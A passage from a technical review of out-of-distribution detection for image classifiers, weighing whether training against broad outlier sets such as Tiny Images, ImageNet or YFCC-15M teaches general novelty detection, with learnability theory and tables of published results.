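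Finally, a boundary may be easier to learn than a full model of the familiar images, because the model must also capture how common each kind of image is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates this with the same pair of bell curves as Kalan and Kpotufe's example, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. The most accurate model of the familiar inputs is the curve centred on 0, and flagging inputs to which it gives low density yields an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far to the left, yields 92.1%, which is the best possible result because this model ranks inputs from left to right.

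In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik similarly argue that comparing two densities is a principled method, not just a patch for density models that fail. But the comparison requires outliers from the correct side, as the earlier failure on outliers centred on −2 showed. The familiar inputs alone don't reveal which side that is.

### Scattered anomalies and the size of image space

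Classical anomaly detection assumes that familiar cases resemble one another, while anomalies may each be unusual in a different way, so past anomalies are little help in predicting the next one. On this view, it makes sense to describe the familiar cases and flag whatever doesn't fit.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a version of this objection. For a class of "anything else" to work, its examples must share some structure and represent what the system will later meet, but the unfamiliar things on real roads are different each time. One experiment trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra, unfamiliar class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This illustrates the problem well, but an outlier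 set with only two kinds of object is extremely narrow, so the result is weak evidence about ImageNet. The number of examples isn't decisive either, since as few as 64 outlier images can be enough in some tests.

The classical view is strongest when outliers could lie anywhere in the space of possible inputs, because random training examples could not cover that space. A 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 values. Splitting the range of each value into just two halves, dark and bright, produces about 10^925 regions, and no training set could reach more than a negligible share of them.

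Random noise is very unlikely to produce a photograph, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. Take 1,000 separate pairs of neighbouring pixels, and suppose that in a typical photograph the two values differ by less than a tenth of the full range in at least 800 pairs. In uniform noise, each pair has a 19% chance of being that close, so the chance that at least 800 are is below 10⁻³⁷⁷.

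Natural images therefore occupy a minute part of the space, which considerably weakens the classical objection. A camera's detector needs to be right about the images cameras produce, and its behaviour on other grids of pixels hardly matters. Photographs of other things lie in the same small part, so they are examples of inputs the detector might actually get wrong. But this part still contains every scene anyone could photograph, and a sample from it can miss whole kinds of scene. Sensor faults can also produce images unlike any normal photograph.

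### Near novelty

These arguments don't help much when the unfamiliar thing closely resembles a familiar one. Suppose a system is trained to recognise 120 dog breeds and is then shown another breed. The picture contains fur, four legs and perhaps a lead, as pictures of the known breeds do, so nothing in it is obviously unfamiliar. To reject it, the detector must capture how much dogs vary within each known breed, which seems at least as hard as telling those breeds apart.

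If we build one detector for each breed, with that breed as its only familiar class, the detectors together can recognise breeds. So if detection were always easy, recognition would be easy too. Detection results are weaker on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 than on house numbers, which fits this account.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on some of the classes in standard small datasets and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar images. They found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unseen ones. They then tested classifiers of many designs trained on ImageNet-1K, taking the unseen classes from ImageNet-21K-P. The correlation was 0.88 for 1,000 unseen classes close to the known ones in the WordNet hierarchy, and 0.63 for 1,000 distant ones. We would expect this pattern if detecting unfamiliar classes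 depends more on recognition when they are close to the known ones.

Better closed-set training alone also improved detection. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones, longer training, stronger augmentation and similar changes raised AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%. The detector used the ordinary softmax score and was trained without outliers.

The unseen classes' similarity to the known ones affected detection far more than their number did. Raising the number of unseen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while choosing classes closer to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6. In a test on bird species, Vaze and colleagues graded similarity by attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. Their classifier named 86.2% of the known birds correctly. Its AUROC for detecting unseen species was 88.3% for the least similar species and 79.3%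 for the more similar ones.

Calibration has been proposed as an explanation for why more accurate classifiers are better at detecting new classes. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. With unlimited data, the standard training loss would produce perfect calibration, so more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. The last step is weak because calibration is an average over familiar images and doesn't constrain the classifier's confidence on classes that never occur among them.

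Later work found that the link between accuracy and detection is much less general. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) confirmed it on small datasets but found the reverse relationship on large ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture fixed by comparing 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Averaged over 21 detectors and eight unfamiliar datasets, detection improved with accuracy up to the original model's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly (rank correlation −0.08).

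Most of the models with accuracy below 76.19% had undergone adversarial training, which makes networks more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs but less accurate. Part of the rising trend may therefore reflect this one kind of training. Above 76.19%, Krumpl and colleagues found that techniques such as blending pairs of training images can raise accuracy while compressing the network's features, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

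These findings don't contradict the argument about dog breeds. Rejecting a new breed requires knowledge of the known ones, but accuracy measures only how well a classifier chooses among them. A training recipe can improve those choices while discarding information that a detector needs.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any algorithm could guarantee good detection. Their paper extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which they published in 2022. In their setting, the algorithm trains on n labelled familiar examples and no outliers, and then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The risk of a rule h is

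R(h) = (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h),

where R_in is its average loss on familiar inputs, R_out its average loss on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A situation consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and a value of α. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if some algorithm satisfies, in every one of them,

expected R(hₙ) − lowest achievable R(h) ≤ ε(n),

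where hₙ is the rule it learns from n examples and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. This doesn't require perfect detection. It requires the algorithm to approach the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

Familiar images alone can't identify the best detection rule when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones show car parks, and that the car park images in the two groups are indistinguishable. If α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, accepting car parks misses outliers on 0.5α of inputs, while rejecting them raises false alarms on 0.2(1 − α). Rejecting them is better only if α is above 2/7, or about 29%. Neither α nor the share of unfamiliar images that show car parks can be estimated from familiar training images, however many there are. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm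 can learn detection in every possible situation if it has at least two rules to choose from that flag different inputs. They prove a corresponding result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α.

Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. A finite sample leaves gaps, and an input in one of them could be familiar or unfamiliar and still be consistent with the sample. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if the available rules have a finite VC dimension, a measure of their complexity. Ordinary classification is normally learnable when this measure is finite.

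When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for it to guarantee anything useful at realistic sample sizes. A more informative condition for learnability applies when only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. For each of them, a single rule must come arbitrarily close to the best result on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. This is plausible when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

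In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can vary between situations. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, but that detection becomes learnable if the two are always more than a fixed distance τ apart.

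One algorithm accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the training examples could make it unfamiliar. If a gap of τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a familiar example and flags the rest. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms decline as more examples fill the familiar region. If the size of that region is also bounded, the same number of examples is enough in every situation.

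These conditions closely match the assumption that the familiar domain is narrow and everything else is far away. But the task can still require a huge number of examples. Filling a cube with examples spaced a tenth of its width apart takes about 10 examples in one dimension, 1,000 in three, and 10 to the power 3,072 in the raw pixel space of a 32-by-32 color image. In practice, familiar and unfamiliar inputs have to be separated in a representation with far fewer important dimensions.

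These theorems show that familiar images alone don't determine where unfamiliar ones lie, so an outlier set or some assumption about the gap has to provide that information. The theorems don't rule out using an outlier set, because the algorithms they cover train without outliers.

### What common detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing. Some measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the image came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates the two. The airplane looks nothing like either animal, but training did not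 require the model to represent that difference.

The extended version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a case where detection was clearly harder than closed-set recognition. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but a detector using distances between its features separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

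A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. ImageNet classifiers are often unsure about familiar pictures that contain several known objects, and their uncertainty separates these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. They are also as confident on striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as they are on familiar images.

Li and colleagues also doubt that training with outliers solves the problem. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, Outlier Exposure improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. In another test, relying on the features that best separated one unfamiliar dataset from ImageNet made detection worse on other datasets.

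The criticism of confidence scores is hard to dispute, but it is less decisive against a two-class detector. The density-ratio result shows that such a detector does estimate the probability that an image is familiar, although only relative to its outlier set. Li and colleagues describe an "anything else" class as the most natural remedy, but they doubt that anyone can collect representative examples for it. The disagreement is therefore still about whether a dataset such as ImageNet or LAION can stand in for all natural images. The loss of accuracy on altered images is a real drawback for a system meant to keep working in snow, but it matters less when the system is meant to flag snow.

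*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) adds that some detectors fail because the model was trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class. One detector of unfamiliar documents, tested with memos that the model had trained on, had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below guessing. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

Even in tests without this mistake, a linear rule fitted with labelled outliers outperformed the detectors fitted only to familiar inputs. Its AUROC was between 87% and 100% across 19 settings. The features usually contained the necessary information, but the detectors had no means of selecting the useful ones. Training with outliers can provide a way to select them, although Lee and Kang's results show that the selection can easily apply to only one dataset.

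### When "easier" holds

Detection is likely to be easier than recognition when a clear gap separates familiar from unfamiliar images in the model's learned features, and when the training examples cover the familiar region well. If the model is trained on outliers, it must also learn cues that work beyond the sources of its outlier set. A living room is easy for a road-scene detector to flag because almost everything in the picture differs from a street, and the detector doesn't need to recognize a sofa. A deer on a road is harder because most of the picture is familiar. But deer don't look much like any of the known classes, so a model trained with other animals as outliers has a reasonable chance of detecting one.

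Rickshaws are harder still because, as Bevandić and colleagues note, they resemble motorcycles and cars, both familiar in road scenes. To reject a rickshaw, the detector must have learned how much cars and motorcycles can vary, which is much the same as what it would need to learn to recognise them. A broad outlier set may help if it contains rickshaws or similar vehicles, but the designer first has to decide whether a rickshaw should count as unfamiliar or as an unusual kind of car.

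## Experiments that train classifiers against large outlier sets

Training against a broad outlier set is useful only if the cues a model learns from it also work on images from other sources. Hendrycks and colleagues designed Outlier Exposure to test this, and most later experiments are variations on their design.

### How Outlier Exposure works

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a classifier that already works on its familiar images, then continue training it with an added penalty. Let f_c(x) be the probability that the classifier gives class c for image x, with K classes in all. The new loss is

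average of −log f_y(x) over familiar images x with correct class y
+ 0.5 × average of −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′) over outliers x′,

where the sum runs over all K classes. The term for familiar images is the ordinary classification loss. The term for outliers is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, which is why people call this a uniform target.

Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier assigns an outlier a probability of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. The outlier term of the loss is then 4.15, compared with 2.30 for a uniform output. At a weight of 0.5, the difference adds 0.93 to the loss, about the same as the loss from giving a familiar image's correct class a probability of 40%. The outlier term therefore penalizes confidence on outliers, but not so heavily that becoming unsure about everything would reduce the classifier's total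 loss.

Hendrycks and colleagues settled early on the weight of 0.5 as a compromise, using practice outliers they made themselves. Some were noise, and others were familiar images that they cut into 16 squares and shuffled, blended in pairs or inverted in colour. They wanted a weight that barely affected accuracy on familiar images, and they never adjusted it to suit the test outliers. Earlier methods, by contrast, were often tuned separately for each kind of test outlier, which a designer can't do without knowing what outliers to expect.

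For the CIFAR sets, ordinary training took 100 passes through the familiar images, and fine-tuning with the outliers took ten more at a much lower learning rate. Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classification error from 5.16% to 5.27%. Including the outliers from the beginning gave a lower error, 4.26%, and fewer false alarms, but it took more time and memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues also removed overlap between the outliers and the test images. They deleted every Tiny Images picture that appears in the CIFAR datasets. For larger pictures, they used the full ImageNet collection as the outlier set but removed ImageNet-1K, because some of its classes served as test outliers.

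### Results on far and near novelty

The table shows FPR95, here the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and is unrelated to Tiny Images. Places365 has 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 categories. The averages over all tests come from Hendrycks and colleagues. Several of their test sets contain noise, computer-drawn blobs or emojis, so the last two columns give the averages without those sets.

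| Familiar set | Outlier set | All tests, before | All tests, after | No artificial images, before | No artificial images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 65.3% | 3.5% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 63.5% | 28.2% | 69.4% | 50.7% |

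Outlier Exposure helps in every row, but for CIFAR-100 and Places365 much of the reported improvement comes from artificial images that no camera would produce. On the remaining tests, both detectors still flag about half of familiar images, which would make them useless in most applications.

Training against an outlier set cuts a Tiny ImageNet classifier's false alarms on Places365 photographs from 63.6% to 0.4%. This drop is almost suspiciously large. Tiny ImageNet's pictures are cropped around their main object, so a detector could do well by noticing that whole scenes are framed differently. When the test pictures came from 800 other ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues cropped in the same way where they could, false alarms fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. This is still a large improvement, but these pictures come from the same collection as the outlier set.

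Outlier Exposure does worst on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the familiar ones. Places69 contains scenes from 69 categories that Places365 lacks. With Places365 as the familiar set, FPR95 on Places69 was 87.3% before Outlier Exposure and 87.5% after. ImageNet's categories are nouns, mostly names of objects, and learning to reject pictures of objects evidently doesn't help a model tell a new kind of room or street from the ones it knows.

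With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, training with outliers reduced FPR95 from 43.5% to 28.0%. With the roles reversed, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. Missing content probably doesn't explain the smaller gain, because CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, the outlier set, which must contain many other pictures of cats, ships and lorries. The classifier may have seen too few of them, since fine-tuning used only about 1% of the collection. But lorries are also harder to reject when the familiar classes include pickup trucks. Coverage is therefore an incomplete explanation of when outlier training works, because an outlier set can contain the right kind of image and still not help much.

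In their comparison of out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition, Wang and colleagues later found a smaller benefit for CIFAR-100. Their training outliers were 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images, excluding classes that appear in their scene test sets. Average AUROC over six tests rose only from 78.7% to 79.6%. It rose by about ten points on house numbers and nine on textures, but fell by four to seven points on three sets of scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the same outliers raised the average from 93.4% to 98.6% and improved every test. The benefit of a given outlier set therefore depends heavily on how varied the familiar images are.

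### What the outlier set has to contain

Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the outlier set. Using familiar images with added noise as outliers failed, because the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. They then tried images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The GAN made images close to the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.3% with no outliers and 37.3% with the GAN's images. Fine-tuning the same network on Tiny Images reduced it to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. Real photographs worked better than the synthetic images of 2018, but image generators have improved greatly since.

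Using only 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images, fewer than one in a thousand, made a negligible difference to the results, and experiments with a single familiar class have worked with far fewer. This weakens the case for expecting LAION to beat ImageNet because it is bigger. Being able to use smaller sets has also made research easier since Tiny Images was withdrawn. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared.

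The variety of the outliers mattered more. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averaged 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and barely changed after that. For comparison, the average on the main set of tests was 59.2% with no outliers and 90.5% with Tiny Images. Thirty classes of everyday things can't cover the visual world, so this is good evidence that outliers teach the classifier something general and don't need to cover everything it might meet. However, the curve may have levelled off because the tests were too easy for further variety to improve the scores.

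Hendrycks and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 hardly helps as an outlier set for CIFAR-100, and they cite this as further evidence that variety matters. The comparison is ambiguous, because ten classes from CIFAR-100, the same number as in CIFAR-10, were enough to help a CIFAR-10 classifier a great deal. Variety relative to the familiar images seems to be what counts. Ten kinds of animal and vehicle add little contrast when the familiar set already contains a hundred kinds of thing.

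The most striking evidence for the teaching reading comes from the house-number classifier. After fine-tuning with Tiny Images, its false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on emojis and other icons, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. Few photographs look like an emoji, so the classifier must have learned something about house numbers and not just about its outliers. The letters are a better test because they closely resemble digits (Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove characters such as "O" and "l"). But house-number images are very uniform, and the classifier was already good at detecting unfamiliar images before it saw any outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found no such transfer to handwritten digits when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set.

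None of these experiments directly tests whether an outlier set needs to contain different kinds of images in realistic proportions. The closest evidence is that 50,000 images worked as well as far more, and that CIFAR-100, whose classes are all the same size, worked nearly as well as a web collection. If realistic proportions were important, CIFAR-100 should have done much worse.

### Choosing harder outliers

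Most pictures in a broad collection are easy to tell from the familiar images, and a model soon stops learning from them. The obvious remedy is to train mainly on the outliers that are still hard for the model to distinguish, and some usually remain. Tamang and colleagues show that after ordinary Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, a model still assigns some photographs of unfamiliar scenes at least as much confidence as familiar images.

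When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise and other images without realistic local detail. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report that the outliers that leave the model most uncertain tend to be of a few types, so a model trained on them can see only a narrow sample of a broad collection. They found that keeping the selection diverse was critical.

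Shen and colleagues compared several of these methods. They used Tiny ImageNet as the outliers when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, and the cleaned version of the full ImageNet when ImageNet-1K was. The table gives FPR95 in the other sense, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Use of outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
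| Highest softmax probability | None | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | None | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | As they are | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM | Selects those near the boundary | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| MixOE | Blends them with familiar images | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| DivOE | Alters them to extend their range | 11.7% | 60.1% |
| RecOE | Learns a subspace from them | 4.4% | 36.3% |

POEM did worse than plain Outlier Exposure on both datasets. Its selection of outliers may not be the reason, since POEM also differs in how it trains on the outliers it selects. It scored close to EnergyOE, another variant, which got 18.2% and 66.9%. But nothing in these results suggests that choosing hard outliers makes a broad set much more useful.

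The ImageNet column is a more serious problem for the stand-in claim. Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers, flags images whose internal features lie far from those of the familiar classes. It wrongly accepted 49.5% of unfamiliar images, while Outlier Exposure accepted 61.9% despite training with millions of images from thousands of additional classes. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the detectors without outliers use a model with 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while fine-tuning with outliers produced models with about 76%. Even so, a large outlier set evidently doesn't make up for a weak method of scoring how unfamiliar an image is.

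### Mixing and altering outliers

MixOE instead makes difficult examples from easy ones by blending a familiar picture with an outlier, pixel by pixel, so that the results lie between the two collections. Training on these blends is meant to make the classifier's confidence fall gradually from familiar to unfamiliar images, and already be low for a new bird species that looks much like the known ones.

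In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, MixOE barely changed FPR95 on CIFAR-10, lowering it from 13.8% to 13.6%, and raised it by eight points on ImageNet-1K. The tests mostly contain textures, scenes and wildlife rather than close relatives of the familiar classes, so they may understate the benefit of a method designed for fine distinctions. A blend of a dog and a teapot also doesn't look like any real animal. Training a model to detect blends may teach it to detect traces of blending, much as training with noise teaches it to detect noise.

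*Diversified Outlier Exposure* introduces DivOE, a method that pushes outliers towards the border of the familiar region. DivOE improved on plain Outlier Exposure by about two points on both datasets. The gain was small but varied little between training runs.

### Generating outliers

Image generators can produce outliers on demand, which may be useful when no suitable photographs exist. *RODEO* (2025) compares several sources of outliers across very different familiar datasets. Its own method makes outliers suited to each dataset with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The detectors are also trained to resist images designed to mislead them, but the AUROC figures below are for ordinary test images.

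| Familiar images | Noise | ImageNet | Blends with ImageNet | Generated to suit the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 87.3% | 59.4% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 79.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 60.1% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 99.4% |
| Industrial products | 41.9% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Head CT scans | 59.0% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 87.3% |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3% | 69.3% | 57.3% | 76.3% |
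| Covid-19 images | 40.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% | 79.6% |

For everyday photographs, ImageNet works as well as outliers generated for the purpose. For head scans, it is barely better than noise, while generated outliers raise AUROC by more than 25 points. This is roughly what one would expect if ImageNet is a reasonable sample of ordinary photographs but not of other kinds of images, since photographs of everyday objects don't show how a scan of an injured head differs from a normal one. Medical scans arguably aren't "natural images", but a hospital that used ImageNet as a stand-in for unfamiliar scans would get a poor detector.

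Generating outliers alone doesn't reliably improve detection. Outliers made by prompting a diffusion model in a different way gave an AUROC of only 58.2% on CIFAR-10. On a set of tumour images, they gave 42.7%, compared with 71.8% for ImageNet. On industrial products, ImageNet did slightly better than even the method designed to adapt.

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) focus on making outliers that are close to the familiar images. They add two aims to the training of a GAN. Its images should be similar to familiar ones, by a measure that matches human judgements, and a group of classifiers should disagree about what the images show. The resulting images contain pieces of the original classes in odd arrangements and usually don't depict anything recognisable.

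They then fine-tuned CIFAR-100 classifiers on different outlier sets and tested them on other images. The figures here are AUROC for a ResNet-50 network.

| Outliers in training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| House numbers | (in training) | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | (in training) | 83.1% |
| Generated near outliers | 87.0% | 81.7% | 84.4% |

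The closer the outliers were to CIFAR-100, the more they helped, even in detecting house numbers, which look nothing like the generated pictures. The order was the same with a second network. This is unusual support for the teaching reading because the best outlier set contained no real things. The result also fits the theoretical finding that outliers near the familiar region are the most informative.

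However, Mukhoti and colleagues used only narrow sets of real outliers, so they didn't make the comparison that matters most here, which is whether generated near outliers are better than Tiny Images or ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 result suggests they might be, since AUROC rose by 2.7 points, while Hendrycks and colleagues gained only 0.3 with Tiny Images. But the two studies used different networks.

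*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tests more directly whether the outlier set must contain what the detector will later encounter. Its researchers painted synthetic objects into street photographs, choosing from 90 kinds of object that ChatGPT had proposed without information about the test sets. Twenty of the 90 turned out to occur in the tests. Removing those 20 from training lowered one model's performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing 20 kinds that never occur in the tests lowered it by less than one point. A different model lost 4.1 points on one of the tests.

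The researchers conclude that the loss came from reduced variety, not from the missing test objects. This is mostly convincing for the first model, though the slightly larger loss for the overlapping kinds suggests that training on the test objects helps somewhat. The remaining 70 kinds may also include close relatives of the ones removed. Still, few experiments separate coverage from variety so cleanly, and the result favours the teaching interpretation.

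### Learning a subspace from the outliers

The large improvement in the comparison by Shen and colleagues came from their own method, RecOE, which uses the same outlier images but changes what the model learns from them. A network represents each image internally as a list of numbers called features. Outlier Exposure affects these features only indirectly, through the class probabilities, whereas RecOE acts on them directly by fitting one low-dimensional subspace to the features of familiar images and another to the features of outliers.

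A subspace here is like a flat sheet running through a higher-dimensional space. To see how well it describes an image, RecOE projects the image's features z onto the sheet and measures what is lost:

E(z) = ‖z − UUᵀz‖²,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the sheet. The familiarity score is the error for the outlier subspace minus the error for the familiar one. As a small example, let features have two numbers, with the horizontal axis as the familiar subspace and the vertical axis as the outlier subspace. Features of (0.8, 0.6) lose 0.36 when projected onto the horizontal axis and 0.64 when projected onto the vertical one, so the score is 0.28 and the image counts as slightly familiar. (The real method first scales the features to a standard length and subtracts an average.)

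Training adjusts both subspaces and the network together. One part of the loss makes each subspace describe its own images well. A second part penalises each subspace for describing the other collection's images too well, up to a set margin, and a smaller third part discourages the subspaces from sharing directions. Removing the second part had the largest effect, raising FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%.

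On ImageNet-1K, RecOE wrongly accepted 36.3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 61.9% for Outlier Exposure using the same outliers. Its advantage was greatest on near novelty, where it accepted 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for VPC, the next best method, and 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far novelty, Mahalanobis++ did slightly better without any outliers, accepting 27.9% to RecOE's 31.5%. A broad outlier set therefore seems able to help with near novelty if the model uses it well.

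The outliers' contribution to RecOE's performance is less clear. A version using only the familiar subspace accepted 38.2% of unfamiliar images, almost matching the full method, while a version using only the outlier subspace accepted 76.6%. This agrees with the classical view that familiar images share a structure and unfamiliar ones don't. But the familiar-only version may still have used outliers during training to push outlier features away from the familiar subspace, so it wasn't necessarily trained without them.

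Shen and colleagues also tried a narrower outlier set, with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers. RecOE accepted fewer unfamiliar images than Outlier Exposure, 63.6% against 69.2%, but its AUROC was lower, at 80.8% against 85.8%. They take this as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend only on a diverse outlier set, but the mixed result supports that only weakly. The familiar set also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much the narrower outlier set worsened detection.

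### Outliers from web-scale collections

A literature search found no study that trains a detector with LAION itself as the outlier set. The closest substitute is YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that formed part of CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues compared training on YFCC-15M outliers with training on Places, which contains only scenes, and with training on no outliers. For each set of known classes, they tested on unseen classes that were easy or hard to tell from the known ones. The table gives the AUROC when images are ranked by their highest raw class score.

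| Familiar set | Unseen classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | Hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Bird species | Easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Bird species | Hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Car models | Easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Car models | Hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft models | Easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
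| Aircraft models | Hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

The broader collection did worse in every row, and in every row it was worse than using no outliers. Two further tests used familiar ImageNet classes in altered form, as corrupted photographs or as drawings and other artwork. Both outlier sets made these harder to detect too, though YFCC-15M did slightly less damage than Places. Over all ten tests, the individual results average 82.7% with no outliers, 79.1% with Places and 74.0% with YFCC-15M. (Wang and colleagues give overall figures of 78.9% for Places and 71.5% for YFCC-15M, which don't quite match their individual results.)

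Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the test images and the outlier set. They measured how far the features of each test image lay from those of its nearest neighbours in the outlier set, and found that detection was worse where the distance was greater. The nearest neighbours of an unfamiliar test image were usually in the outlier set in the small experiments, but often weren't in the large ones. On this account, Outlier Exposure did so well on CIFAR-10 because its outliers happened to resemble the test images. That is the main explanation to rule out before concluding that training on outliers teaches a classifier to detect unfamiliar images in general.

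Distance explains why a collection might not help, but it doesn't fully explain why it would do harm. An unseen aircraft model differs from the known ones in details such as the shape of the tail. Very few Flickr photographs would help a classifier notice these details, but learning to give low confidence to beaches and birthday parties shouldn't make it worse at noticing them. The added training may have weakened the fine detail in the network's features. It's also possible that YFCC-15M contains many pictures of familiar things, especially ImageNet's thousand classes, and that penalizing confidence on them damaged the classifier. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

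The results for ImageNet-1K are also hard to reconcile with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that plain Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 76.7% to 81.6%. Shen and colleagues took their outliers from other ImageNet classes and tested mostly on far novelty. Wang and colleagues took their unseen classes from the wider ImageNet collection, so the familiar and unfamiliar pictures came from the same source and the detector couldn't rely on differences in style.

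Familiar content would be a more severe problem with LAION. Researchers can use ImageNet's labels to drop the familiar classes from the outlier set before training. LAION has no class labels, so they would have to filter it by caption or with another model, and any mistakes would leave familiar things among the outliers. A road-scene detector can still work fairly well if street photographs are a small part of the collection, but the subjects of a classifier with a thousand everyday classes would appear throughout LAION.

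Web collections cause a different problem when the model has already been trained on them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC-15M as the outlier set, using each of about 24 datasets in turn as the familiar data. They found no consistent relation between detection performance and the test images' distance from the outliers. They suggest that training CLIP to treat its own training images as outliers damaged its useful representation.

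## Experiments with very few outlier images

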